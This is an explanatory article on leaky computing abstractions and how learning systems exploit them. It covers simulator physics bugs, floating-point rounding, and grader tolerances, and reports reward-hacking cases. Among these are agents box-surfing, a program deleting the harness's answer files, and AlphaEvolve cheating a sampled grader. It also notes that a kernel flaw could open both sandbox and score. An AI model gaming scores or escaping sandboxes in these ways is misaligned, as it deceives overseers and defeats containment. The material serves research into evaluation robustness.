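# Leaky computing abstractions as routes for reward hacking and sandbox escape

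## Abstractions, leaks and what an AI system can gain from them

In computing, an abstraction is a simplified description of a system that lets people use it without knowing how it works underneath. Someone who saves a document, for example, deals with names and folders and can ignore the disk. An abstraction leaks when the details it hides make the system behave differently from the description. Most leaks are a nuisance that makes a program run slowly or give an odd answer for reasons its author cannot see. Leaks matter more in artificial intelligence because developers train AI systems inside simulated worlds, score their answers with testing software and confine them with security software, all of which depend on layers that the developers did not write and seldom look at. A leak can give an AI system a score it did not earn, or access to something the developers meant to keep out of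 its reach.

### Spolsky's law

The programmer Joel Spolsky named the problem in *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (Joel on Software, 2002), which states that "All non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky." His main example is the internet protocol TCP, which runs on top of another protocol, IP. IP moves small packets of data between machines but doesn't guarantee that they arrive intact, in order or at all. TCP makes the connection look reliable to programs by checking what arrived, getting missing packets resent and putting everything in order. But it can't get data through a severed cable, and on an overloaded network the connection becomes very slow. In both cases, programmers have to think about the physical network that TCP was meant to hide.

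Some of the essay's other leaks affect only time. A program that reads a large table row by row gets the same numbers as one that reads it column by column, but one may take far longer because the machine fetches memory in blocks and one direction needs many more fetches. Other leaks change the outcome. Spolsky describes a mail system that kept its users' forwarding instructions on another computer but treated the files as if they were local. When the other computer went down, the mail software found no instructions, and a few messages were lost. For ordinary users, a wrong result is usually worse than a slow one. But when an evaluator scores programs by their speed, time is part of the result, so both kinds of leak can affect it.

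Computer arithmetic is also a leaky abstraction. *A Programmer's Perspective*, a Carnegie Mellon University textbook on computer systems, includes a program that prints the squares of 5, 50, 500 and so on. On a typical 32-bit processor, the program correctly gives the square of 5,000 as 25,000,000, but gives the square of 50,000 as −1,794,967,296 instead of 2,500,000,000. When half of the 32-bit patterns represent negative numbers, the largest whole number they can represent is 2,147,483,647, and the pattern computed for the larger square is one that represents a negative number. This happens without any malfunction, because "whole number" in the programming language is a simplified description of something with an upper limit.

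One objection to Spolsky's law, printed in Coding Horror's *All Abstractions Are Failed Abstractions*, is that it is "overly dogmatic", because software libraries for very large integers give exactly the same answers whatever multiplication the processor has built in. The answers are the same, but the time and memory the libraries use depend on the hardware, so the counterexample works only for someone who looks at the answers alone. Spolsky's practical conclusion was only that abstractions "save us time working, but they don't save us time learning". Like his trainee programmers, a person who builds a test for an AI system needs to know something about the layers below the test.

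### One program, from text to transistors

Even a beginner's first program, which prints "hello world" on the screen, relies on several of these layers. The University of Kentucky's *Hello World Program*, a set of teaching slides, traces the steps. A preprocessor expands the programmer's few lines of text, a compiler translates the result into assembly language (a readable form of the processor's own instructions), and an assembler turns that into binary code. A linker then produces an executable file by joining this code to ready-made printing code, which the programmer has probably never read.

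When someone runs the file, the operating system loads the program into memory, decides when it runs and keeps it apart from other programs. It does this through what the *Introduction* to Dive into Systems, another textbook, describes as abstractions over the hardware. The next layer down is the instruction set, the list of operations that the processor's maker commits to supporting. The layer below that is the particular circuitry that carries out those operations. The circuitry is made of logic gates, which are made of transistors that switch voltages.

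Each level relies on a description of the one beneath it. The program's text relies on numbers behaving as they do in mathematics, the running program on having its memory to itself, and the processor on memory keeping what was written to it. In Rowhammer, a fault at the level of electrical charge, repeated access to one row of memory changes bits in neighbouring rows, so memory no longer keeps what was written to it. Someone writing a "hello world" program has no way to foresee this.

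### Weird machines

Security researchers use the term "weird machines" to describe more exactly what happens when a description fails. Dartmouth's web page *What are Weird Machines?* traces the phrase to a 2009 talk. The fullest definition is in Thomas Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017).

Dullien starts with the machine the designer has in mind, which has a set of states and a rule that fixes the next state for every state and input. This machine doesn't exist in hardware, so a programmer writes a program that makes a general-purpose computer imitate it. The computer has vastly more states than the design. Even the toy computer in Dullien's paper has 65,536 memory cells of 32 bits, or about two million bits, and each additional bit doubles the number of possible patterns. Dullien calls a pattern sane if it corresponds to a state in the design.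 Other patterns occur briefly while the computer moves from one sane state to the next. He calls these transitory if the computer is certain to reach the state the design intends, whatever input comes next, and produces no output on the way. He calls all the others weird states, which have no meaning in the design.

An imaginary turnstile shows the idea at a size that fits on a page. Passage costs two coins. The designer thinks of three states: nothing paid, one coin paid, two coins paid. A visitor can insert a coin, press "cancel" to get a coin back, or push the bar. The programmer keeps the count of coins in two bits, which have four possible patterns, and writes these rules:

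- A coin adds one to the count, unless the count is exactly two, in which case the turnstile returns the coin.
- Cancel subtracts one and releases a coin if the tray holds any.
- A push opens the gate if the count is two or more, and then subtracts two.

The programmer forgot that someone might press cancel when nobody has paid. Cancelling then subtracts one from zero, and because an unsigned two-bit count cannot hold minus one, it wraps round to three.

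| Stored bits | Meaning in the design | After a coin | After cancel | After a push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | nothing paid | 01 | 11 (the mistake) | gate stays shut |
| 01 | one coin paid | 10 | 00 | gate stays shut |
| 10 | two coins paid | 10 | 01 | gate opens, then 00 |
| 11 | none | 00 | 10 | gate opens, then 01 |

Nobody designed the state in the last row, but the program's rules still apply to it. A push opens the gate for a visitor who has paid nothing. Pressing cancel again leads back to 10, an ordinary state except that it now records two coins that nobody inserted. Inserting a coin wraps the count round to zero, so the visitor loses the coin. When the program's normal rules operate on weird states like this one, they form an unplanned device that Dullien calls a weird machine, with the visitor's inputs as its instructions.

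In these terms, an exploit is a sequence of inputs that takes the computer into a weird state and from there violates a security property, which is something the design guarantees. For the turnstile, the property might be that nobody passes without paying two coins. A malfunction that lets someone through for free violates this property, but one that loses a coin does not. *How Exploits Impact Computer Science Theory*, in Communications of the ACM, similarly calls an exploit a "constructive proof of vulnerability".

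The turnstile reached its weird state through a programmer's mistake, which Dullien thinks is probably the most common way in practice. He also lists hardware faults, with Rowhammer as the prime example, and errors introduced in storing or copying a program.

How much an attacker gains depends on details left out of the design. Dullien shows this with a small server that stores up to 5,000 pairs of passwords and secrets and releases a secret only to someone who supplies its password. He wrote two versions. One keeps the pairs in a plain list and searches it from end to end. The other is faster and uses linked lists, in which each entry also holds the location of the next. He imagined an attacker who can stop the program at any moment and flip one bit of memory anywhere outside a few protected cells. Against the linked version, one flipped bit is enough to extract another user's secret. Dullien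 proved that the flip gives no significant advantage against the plain version, because an attacker without that power could do as well with at most 10,000 extra exchanges with the server. The proof covers a single flipped bit in a very small program, and there is no reason to expect the same result for an operating system. But both versions fit the same description, so a reader could not tell from the description alone which one was safe.

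Dullien wrote about attackers, but the definitions don't require any intent. A simulated game is also a program that imitates the machine its designer intended, and a learning system's moves are inputs to that program. When hide-and-seek agents learned to "surf" on boxes across a simulated playground, they reached states that the simulator allowed but the game's designers had not intended.

### Bad objectives and faulty environments

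Reward hacking is getting a high score by a route that the designers did not intend and would not accept. The second condition is needed because designers often welcome unintended routes. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played an unconventional move that helped it win a game. No one calls that move reward hacking, and professionals now study the program's ideas.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes from AI research, divides reward hacking by where the fault lies. In some cases the objective is flawed, so the system scores well by doing something other than what the designers wanted. In others the objective may be fine, but bugs or omissions in the environment let the system bypass the challenge. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020), an earlier collection about programs that improve by simulated evolution,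 made a similar distinction between "misspecified fitness functions" and "unintended debugging", in which evolution exposes a bug by exploiting it.

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes the best-known case of a flawed objective. OpenAI was using CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, to test reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Human players understand that the aim is to finish the race, preferably first, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. OpenAI used the points as the reward, assuming that a high score would mean a well-driven race. Instead, the trained system steered its boat in circles in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the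 wrong way, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. DeepMind (2020) explains the result as a side effect of reward shaping, which means rewarding intermediate steps to make learning easier. These added rewards can change which behaviour is best overall.

The mistake in CoastRunners was to use points as a proxy for racing, which is not a leak in the sense used here. The targets reappeared and the points added up as the game's rules provided. A programmer could have checked every layer down to the transistors without finding a fault.

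Designers also cannot count on finding a stand-in that is safe to maximise. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) calls a pair of reward functions, such as the measured one and the true one, unhackable if a gain on the measured one can never come with a loss on the true one. If the system can choose any behaviour, including randomised ones, a pair can be unhackable only if one of the two functions is constant, meaning it rates every behaviour the same. If the choice is limited to a finite set of behaviours, however, useful unhackable pairs always exist. Leaks are a separate problem because they can spoil a test even when its objective is exactly right.

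Dharna and colleagues concede that the boundary between their categories is "necessarily fuzzy", because the reward and the limits of the environment together specify the task. Even the boat example is less clear than it seems, because the same points would probably not have taught the boat to go in circles if the targets had been laid out differently or there had been no lagoon.

Dharna and colleagues also describe a case from StarCraft II, a strategy game, that is even harder to classify. Researchers were training agents to command small armies, and the rewards rose as they had hoped. When they watched the play, they found that the agents were leaving the zone in which the training software controlled them. The game's built-in opponent software then took over the armies and fought rather well. The researchers changed the boundary to prevent the handover, so Dharna and colleagues class the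 case as a faulty environment. They write that it would have counted as a flawed reward if the researchers had deducted points for the handover instead. Because the label depends on the chosen repair as well as on what went wrong, the division is a decent guide to repairs but can't reliably show how often each kind of fault occurs.

Leaks also make up only part of the environment category. In an early version of the hide-and-seek game, the play area had no boundary, and the hiders won by picking up a wall and running away with it indefinitely. This was a design oversight rather than a leak, because the simulator worked as described and the designers had not enclosed the play area.

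### A false score, or a way out

What an AI system can gain from a leak depends on what the leak exposes. In a typical test, that could be the evaluation harness, the software that gives the system a task, runs its answer and computes the score. It could also be whatever lies outside the sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what a program or AI agent can reach. A common form of sandbox is the container, which keeps programs apart while they share the host's operating system kernel, the core of the system that controls the hardware. A container is also an abstraction, because it looks like a separate computer to the programs inside it and hides the shared kernel.

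An AI system can get a false score without escaping its sandbox. The box-surfing agents never left their simulator, and the harm was to the experiment, because the score did not measure what the researchers thought it did. A false score does more harm during training, when the reward strengthens whatever behaviour produced it. A system that gains access beyond the sandbox, as in the escapes of 2026, can affect machines and people unconnected to the test, even if its score doesn't change. The two problems need separate fixes, because correcting a score does not close a sandbox boundary and a sealed sandbox can still contain a simulator with bad physics.

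Dharna and colleagues' anecdotes are not enough to support their conclusion that a system will leave its sandbox whenever doing so would achieve its goal. They selected the anecdotes for being surprising, so the collection cannot show how often systems could have left but did not.

One leak can give both gains. If the harness and the answer it is judging run in separate containers on the same host, a flaw in the shared kernel that opens the sandbox may also give access to the score. A simpler leak appeared in an experiment on automatic program repair that Lehman and colleagues report. The harness compared each candidate's output with the correct output, which it kept in text files that the candidates could alter. One candidate deleted the files, which left the harness with nothing to compare against, so it gave perfect scores to that program and all the others in its generation. The researchers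 noticed the sudden perfect scores, read the code, and found that the programs were still broken.

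## Simulated worlds: integration error, contact bugs and learned models

Objects in a physics simulator appear to move smoothly, but the program calculates their positions only at separate moments, often a few thousandths of a second apart. At each moment it adds up the forces on every object, updates the velocities and positions, and advances the clock by a fixed amount called the time step.

Errors enter a simulation at several points. A real force changes while an object moves, but the simplest programs hold it constant for each time step. Two objects that should have bounced off each other may already overlap by the next calculation, so the program needs a rule for pushing them apart. The computer also rounds the numbers it stores. Designers leave out parts of real physics, either to save computing time or because they never thought of them. A learning system earns its reward in the simulation,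 so training can strengthen behaviour that works only because of an error.

### Energy from nowhere

A weight on a frictionless spring shows what goes wrong when a program holds the force constant. The spring pulls the weight back towards its resting point with an acceleration of ω²x, where x is the distance from that point and ω sets how fast the weight swings to and fro. The simplest way to simulate this is the Euler method, which uses the position x and velocity v at the start of a step of length h to calculate both values at the end:

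- new position = x + hv
- new velocity = v − hω²x

The weight's energy per unit of mass is ½(v² + ω²x²), its kinetic energy plus the energy in the stretched spring. A real frictionless spring would keep this total constant. But when we substitute the new position and velocity into the formula, the terms containing xv cancel, leaving the old energy times 1 + h²ω². That factor is always greater than one, so every step adds energy.

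With ω = 10 and h = 0.01 seconds, the factor is 1.01, so 100 steps, or one simulated second, multiply the energy by about 2.7. The first step shows where the extra energy comes from. Suppose the weight starts at rest at x = 1, with an energy of 50. Because its velocity is zero, the method leaves its position unchanged, so the spring keeps all its stored energy. But the spring's pull also gives the weight a velocity of −1, which adds 0.5 to the total energy.

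The error depends heavily on how fast things move. If ω is 20 instead of 10, the same simulated second multiplies the energy by about 50. A designer who tests the simulator with slow movements may see nothing wrong.

Karl Sims ran into this problem in the 1990s while evolving virtual creatures made of connected blocks. According to Lehman and colleagues, his simulator used the simple Euler method, which worked well for typical motion. But when Sims selected creatures for swimming, some evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly. The accumulated errors in effect gave them free energy, which let them swim at unrealistic speeds. A jointed creature in water is much more complicated than a weight on a spring, so we can't use the formula to calculate how much energy they gained, but it does show why they could exploit the errors by twitching quickly but not by paddling slowly.

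In a later experiment, evolution exploited the way a simulator chose its time step. Nick Cheney and colleagues were evolving soft robots made of small cells, and their simulator adjusted the step for each robot to save computing time. It estimated that robots with many cells were less stable, so it gave them short steps and gave robots with few cells long ones. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, and the long steps let their lowest cells sink into the ground between calculations. The simulator corrected this by pushing the cells back up, which made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. In response, Cheney's team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum size of a robot and changed how the simulator chose its step.

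### Objects that touch

Contact is difficult to simulate even with a short time step, because the program has to decide when two shapes touch and how hard to push them apart. Sims's creatures also exploited an error in the collision code that threw them into the air "like impossibly-strong grasshoppers" when two corners of their own bodies met in a certain way. In the video game NERO, whose robots evolve during play, the robots learned to wiggle straight up vertical walls because of a little-known bug in the game's commercial engine.

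The hide-and-seek experiment that Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020 contains two kinds of fault. Two teams of agents played in MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator, among boxes, ramps and walls that they could move and lock in place. The hiders earned a point while all of them stayed out of sight and lost one when a seeker saw any of them, and the seekers received the opposite reward. Neither team was rewarded for touching the objects, but the hiders learned to build shelters, the seekers learned to climb in over ramps, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps away.

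The seekers responded by box surfing. They brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed the ramp onto the box, and rode it to the hiders' shelter. A person standing on a box can't do this without something outside the box to push against. But Baker's agents moved by applying a force directly to themselves, whether or not they were on the ground, so an agent holding the box it stood on could move the box too. Dharna and colleagues call this a bug in the physics simulator, but the cause they quote from OpenAI suggests that the simulator calculated the forces as specified. The designers' simplified way of making agents move was unrealistic.

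One of the hiders' tricks did depend on how the simulator handles contact. They pushed a ramp into a corner of the play area at the right angle, and it passed through the wall, out of the seekers' reach. OpenAI attributes this to MuJoCo's contact physics but doesn't go into detail. MuJoCo lets objects overlap slightly and removes the overlap over several steps, which probably made the trick possible. Packt Hub, a technology news site, also lists a trick in which seekers ran at a wall with a ramp and launched themselves upward.

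Box surfing might not have appeared in a smaller experiment. Seekers developed it in response to hiders locking the ramps, and OpenAI found that runs with smaller training batches didn't reach even the ramp-locking stage in the time allowed. A short trial run is therefore weak evidence that a simulated world has no exploitable bugs.

Contact faults can also ruin the score of a system that behaved normally. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines simulated tests of robot-control models. In one episode, the model LingBot-VA placed a can in a basket and let go. Within one time step the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although no part of the robot was touching it. The can flew out of the basket and the test recorded a failure. A video would show the can flying but not what launched it, because the launch happened between two frames.

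Zhou and colleagues traced the launch to PhysX, the test's physics engine. When PhysX calculates the distance between two shapes, it discards triangles below a fixed size as too thin to use, and the small pieces in the basket's wall fell below that size. PhysX then calculated that the can was inside the wall, typically by about two centimetres, although in the episodes the researchers traced it was typically 15 millimetres away. PhysX removed this false overlap in one step by giving the can a very high speed. A later version of PhysX uses a much smaller threshold. When the researchers recalculated 20 false contacts with that threshold, none of them appeared.

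On five tasks that involved placing objects in thin-walled containers, 40 of LingBot-VA's 44 failures included such an ejection. The test's own scripted demonstration, which used the exact position of every object, failed in the same way. Ejections could also produce false successes, since a can may be thrown out of the basket and land back in it by chance. Nineteen of LingBot-VA's successes included an ejection, and ten of these became failures in a replay of the same actions with the ejections slowed down. LingBot-VA wasn't reward hacking, but a learning system trained on these scores would have received reward for some bad placements and none for many good ones.

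### The software around the world

A simulated world usually runs on software with rules of its own. The StarCraft II agents that handed their armies to the game's built-in player exploited the connection between the research software and the game underneath it. In another failure on the same benchmark, a shaping reward for damaging the enemy taught agents to let enemy shields recover so that they could damage them again. Jakob Foerster, whose account Dharna and colleagues print, recalls that the handover experiments used no shaping rewards, so the handover had a different cause and changing the reward for damage would not have prevented it.

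A simpler example comes from a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin, where students wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One entry, a neural network improved by simulated evolution, encoded its moves in a way that let it choose extremely distant squares. It won many games by immediately playing on one. Its opponents expanded their stored copy of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. An infinite board is a valid abstraction in the rules of a game, but each opponent had to represent it in finite memory.

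Such faults can remain even after long use. A team at the University of Freiburg applied an evolutionary algorithm to Q\*bert, an Atari game that people had been playing for decades. The evolved player finished the first level in a particular way, after which the game did not advance to the next level and awarded points almost without limit. This raised the best score by an AI system from about 24,000 to nearly a million. According to Lehman and colleagues, even the original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know of the bug.

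People find some faults, like the StarCraft handover, only by watching the result. The University of Tsukuba's *EC surprising us again* (2026) describes another, from the automated design of soft robots. A student ran an evolutionary algorithm and sent the supervisor a graph of the best robot's score, which rose and then levelled off as in a successful run. The supervisor knew the problem was tricky and asked for a video, which showed a robot flying away because of a bug in the simulated physics. The supervisor points out that robots are easy to check this way because people can see what they do, while many other optimisation problems have nothing comparable to watch.

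### Worlds learned from data

Some simulators use a neural network instead of hand-written physics. Developers train the network on recordings of a game or a robot to predict what comes next. They then feed its predictions back into it to generate a simulated world, and train an agent there. This can take far fewer resources than training in the original, but the simulated world's rules are only as accurate as the recordings and the network's predictions.

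Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, tried this with a scenario from the video game Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs that monsters throw across a room. They recorded 10,000 games of random play. One network learned to compress each picture into 64 numbers, and a second learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. A very small third network, the agent, then learned to play entirely inside these predictions. Its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counted as solving the task.

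In early experiments the agent found ways of moving that kept the imaginary monsters from firing at all during some games. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent could make it vanish by moving in a certain way. The real game has no such rule. Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons for the exploit. The recordings covered only some of the situations that can arise, and a predictor is often wrong about situations unlike its training data. Their agent also received the predictor's internal state as input, which they compare to letting a player read the game engine's memory instead of just seeing the screen.

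To fix this, Ha and Schmidhuber made the imaginary world less predictable. The predictor produces a range of possible next moments, the program picks one at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much the picks vary. They trained agents at five temperatures and then tested each agent 100 times in the real game.

| Temperature | Average score inside the model | Average score in the real game |
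|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |

At the lowest temperature, the agent was nearly perfect in the model and slightly worse than random play in the game. With so little randomness, the predictor never produced the outcomes in which a monster fires, whatever the agent did. The agent's high score in the model was therefore not an exploit, because there were no fireballs for it to stop or learn to dodge.

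*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, November 2026) shows the same gap between imagined and tested performance in a published learned simulator of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Singh rebuilt the simulator, trained new versions on the 10,000 recorded moments that its developers had released, and used three of these versions to train policies, the programs that choose the robot's movements. These policies earned imagined rewards of 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79, against 2.07 for a policy trained in the published version. When Singh tested all four in a separate MuJoCo model of the robot, the policy from the published version fell in 10 percent of episodes and the other three fell in every episode.

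The recordings contained no falls, so the rebuilt simulators had no examples of falling to learn from. They predicted a fall in at most 0.2 percent of episodes. The failed policies also reached situations six to eight times further from the training data than those reached by a policy that could walk. Singh worked alone with one robot and one gait, and tested nothing on hardware, so the numbers may not carry over to other systems. But the explanation is close to the first one Ha and Schmidhuber gave eight years earlier for a quite different machine.

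### What the remedies cost

Most of the researchers in these stories patched the fault and ran the experiment again. That works when the faults are few. Lehman and colleagues describe how William Punch worked with physicists, using evolution to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The physicists supplied the energy formula. The first results placed all the atoms at a single point. The physicists patched the formula to forbid this, but the next results violated a different physical law. They then ended the collaboration.

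The most direct way to reduce integration error is to shorten the time steps. In the spring example, the energy after one second is 2.7 times its starting value with steps of 0.01 seconds, about 1.65 times with steps of 0.005 seconds and about 1.1 times with steps of 0.001 seconds. But steps of 0.001 seconds require ten times as many calculations as steps of 0.01 seconds, and Cheney's simulator was designed to avoid that sort of extra computation. Shorter steps also do little for errors that don't come from movement. For example, the can in Zhou and colleagues' basket moved less than a millimetre in the step that launched it.

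A better integration method can require much less computation. The semi-implicit Euler method updates the spring's velocity first and then uses the new velocity to update the position. This takes the same amount of work as before, but with ω = 10 and h = 0.01, the energy stays within about 5 percent of its starting value however long the simulation runs. The method works because the quantity v² + ω²x² − hω²xv stays exactly constant, and for small steps that quantity is close to twice the energy. The implicit midpoint rule keeps the spring's energy exactly constant apart from rounding, but it uses the average of the old and new values, so the program has to solve equations to find the new ones. These guarantees apply to smooth forces like a spring's, not to collision detection. They would not have prevented box surfing either, because the designers had given the agents that force deliberately.

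Fixing a contact fault at its source can work much better than imposing a general limit on the simulator. With the smaller threshold in PhysX, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new attempts at the five container tasks, up from 89, and its results on 39 other tasks hardly changed. Zhou and colleagues also tried limiting how fast PhysX may push overlapping objects apart. This slowed the ejections, but leaving the limit on throughout changed the physics that one of the tasks relied on, and LingBot-VA's success rate on that task fell from 90 to 50 percent.

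Randomising the physics makes exploits that depend on exact conditions harder to learn. Designers can vary friction, weight or delays between episodes, or add noise to the predictions as Ha and Schmidhuber did. Too much noise makes the task itself too hard to learn. In their experiment, raising the temperature, which controls the noise, from 1.15 to 1.30 cut the real score from 1,092 to 753. Randomisation also has to vary something that affects the fault. When Zhou and colleagues made the can ten times heavier, it still flew out of the basket in PhysX from 90 percent of starting positions, so randomising its weight would have done little to expose the fault.

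Another remedy for learned simulators is to penalize uncertainty. The developer trains several predictors and subtracts reward wherever they disagree, on the theory that disagreement indicates an unfamiliar situation. Singh tried this in a simulator trained on six million moments from the MuJoCo model. The penalty exceeded any reward the policy could get by walking, so the policy learned to end each imagined episode after a single step. Singh attributes part of the failure to mistakes in how the simulator was trained, and the result is more a warning about setting the penalty badly than evidence against using one.

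Rechecking in a second simulator caught Singh's three failed policies, which had looked better than the working one. Rechecking helps most when the two simulators have different faults. When Zhou and colleagues placed the same can in the same basket, MuJoCo threw it out from 5 percent of starting positions and PhysX from 91 percent. But they also found ejections on two robot benchmarks that run on different simulation platforms. Both platforms use PhysX, so moving a robot from one to the other would not have removed the fault.

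The second simulator also takes work to build and has errors of its own. Singh had to fit the MuJoCo model's motors and friction to the recordings, and after 100 steps its predictions were still worse than assuming that the robot had stopped moving. Singh therefore first checked that a policy known to walk could also walk in the MuJoCo model, and it fell in only 1 of 80 episodes. In a secondary analysis of 19 learned simulators, running the same policy inside them was a better way to predict which ones would produce walking policies than measuring their accuracy eight steps ahead. This check takes little compute, but it requires a policy that already works, which someone training a robot for a new task won't have.

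## Computer arithmetic: rounding, underflow and tolerances

Two simulators with different contact rules can still share a fault, because both use the same kind of computer arithmetic. Computers usually store each number in a fixed number of bits, so they have to round most results to the nearest number they can store. This rounding is separate from the integration errors that Sims's swimming creatures exploited, which came from the method of calculation and would have remained even with exact arithmetic.

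### Numbers with gaps between them

Most scientific software and nearly all neural networks use floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation in binary. In scientific notation, the distance to the Sun is about 1.496 × 10¹¹ metres, written as a few digits and an exponent that places the decimal point. The common 32-bit format, called single precision, has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the digits after the point. The digit before the point is always 1 in ordinary numbers, so the format doesn't store it, and these numbers have 24 binary digits of precision.

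Single precision can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216. Just above this, it can represent only even numbers, so 16,777,216 + 1 lies halfway between 16,777,216 and 16,777,218. The usual rule for ties picks the number whose last stored binary digit is 0, which is 16,777,216. A program that counts events in single precision by adding 1 each time therefore stops at 16,777,216, however many more events occur.

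The order of addition can also change the result. In 32-bit floating point, adding 1 to 16,777,216 and then adding 1 again gives 16,777,216, but adding the two 1s together first gives 16,777,218. Graphics processors split long sums among many small units, so the same formula can give slightly different answers on two machines.

These errors are usually harmless, because rounding in single precision changes the result of one ordinary operation by at most about six parts in a hundred million. But subtraction can remove the correct part of a number and leave the error. For example, adding 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0 instead of 1.

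The gaps shrink as numbers get smaller, but only down to the smallest ordinary positive number, which in single precision is m = 2⁻¹²⁶, or about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸. The next number above m is larger by only about one part in eight million, but the next ordinary number below m is zero. Less precise numbers called denormals can fill that space, but some software switches them off to save time. Any positive result smaller than m then becomes zero, which programmers call underflow.

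OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) shows that this can make a sum depend on the order of addition. The numbers 2.5m, −1.6m and m should add up to 1.9m. A computer that adds the first two first gets 0.9m, which becomes zero, so its total is m. If it adds the last two first, it gets −0.6m, which also becomes zero, so its total is 2.5m.

### A linear network that was not linear

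Jakob Foerster, who wrote the OpenAI post, used underflow to get nonlinear behavior from a deep linear network, which should have been impossible. Each layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights and adds up the results, which is a linear operation. A stack of linear layers is equivalent to a single layer. If one layer doubles a number and the next triples it, one layer that multiplies by six does the same job, and the same holds for layers with thousands of weights. Designers therefore put a nonlinear function between the layers, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. A deep linear network leaves these functions out, so in exact arithmetic it can do only what a single layer can.

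Underflow can replace the missing function, because it turns values smaller than m into zero and leaves larger ones almost unchanged. Foerster divided the signals inside the network by 2¹²⁵, which brought them close to m, and multiplied the output by the same amount. The software, TensorFlow, had denormals switched off for every operation except matrix multiplication, so underflow occurred after each layer.

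Backpropagation, the usual way of training a network, could not have used this. It calculates how a small change in each weight would change the error, by applying calculus to the formulas that the programmer wrote. Those formulas contained only multiplication and addition, so the gradients were those of a perfectly linear network. Foerster instead used evolution strategies, a method that makes small random changes to the weights, runs the network with each set of changes, and moves the weights towards the changes that scored better. It needs only the scores, which came from the arithmetic that the computer actually did.

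The task was to recognise handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard image collection. When trained with backpropagation, the network got 94 percent of its training images and 92 percent of new images right. When trained with evolution strategies, it got more than 99 percent of its training images and 96.7 percent of new images right. Better-chosen weights probably don't explain the gain, because ordinary linear classifiers also level off at around 92 percent on MNIST.

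This was a leak but not reward hacking, because Foerster set up the scaling on purpose and the network really did recognise more digits. Its ability depended on a setting in the underlying software, so the same weights would probably do badly on a system that keeps denormals, and the network's formulas would not explain why.

### Proved robust, but not as computed

The difference between a network's formulas and its arithmetic matters more when someone has proved something about the formulas. Image classifiers can change their answer when the pixels change by amounts too small for a person to notice. A verifier is a program that tries to prove, for a given image, that no change within a set limit has this effect. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) tests a verifier called MIPVerify, which turns the question into an optimisation problem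 and passes it to a commercial solver. In principle, MIPVerify always finds either a proof or a counterexample.

The proofs were about an ideal network that calculates with exact real numbers, so they did not account for rounding in the network people run. They also did not account for rounding in the solver, so strictly they did not prove the claim about the ideal network either.

Jia and Rinard adjusted the brightness of ordinary test images until the verifier's proof held by only a very thin margin. They then searched within the permitted limit for a version of each image that rounding would cause the network to misclassify. They used 32 images from MNIST and 32 from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and tested each with five standard ways of computing the same network, two on ordinary processors and three on graphics processors. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an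 image that the network misclassified although the verifier had ruled this out. One fast method with larger rounding errors than the others accounted for 32 of the 82.

Jia and Rinard chose images at the edge of what the verifier would accept, so this is not a failure rate for ordinary pictures. It matters when an adversary can choose the input. CROWN, a more cautious verifier that sometimes can't decide either way, did better, proving 29 of the 32 original MNIST pictures robust and none of the adjusted ones. But when Jia and Rinard designed the network as well as the input, CROWN approved a network whose answer depended on a difference small enough for rounding to reverse. They found misclassified inputs for all five methods. Anyone who accepts a stranger's network because it passed such a verifier faces this problem.

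### Answers that are nearly right

Rounded results seldom match exactly, so a program that grades numerical answers usually accepts anything within a small tolerance. This can make it accept an answer to an impossible problem. No fraction has a square of exactly 2, but a grader that asks for one and allows an error of one millionth will accept 1.4142136, whose square is about 2.0000001. Tightening the tolerance doesn't help, because a fraction with more digits will still pass. Correctness checks on GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors and that evaluators often score by speed, also rely on tolerances.

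*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applies Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. In AlphaEvolve, a language model rewrites programs, a numerical grader scores what the programs produce, and some of the best programs go into the next round. The paper reports a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited the grader instead of solving the problem.

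AlphaEvolve exploited the grader on the first problem Georgiev and colleagues tried. The task was to find a function with certain properties, and the score depended on areas under curves. The grader estimated these areas from the height of the curve at a limited number of points. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up with a highly irregular one that got an impossibly high score. If a curve has a height of 1 at every sampled point and is almost zero everywhere else, for example, the estimate is the same as for a solid block of height 1, although the curve has hardly any area under it. Georgiev and colleagues did not try the problem again, but they write that they would now allow only step functions with a limited height and a fixed step width. The area under a step function is a sum of rectangles, so the grader could calculate it directly instead of estimating it from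 sample points.

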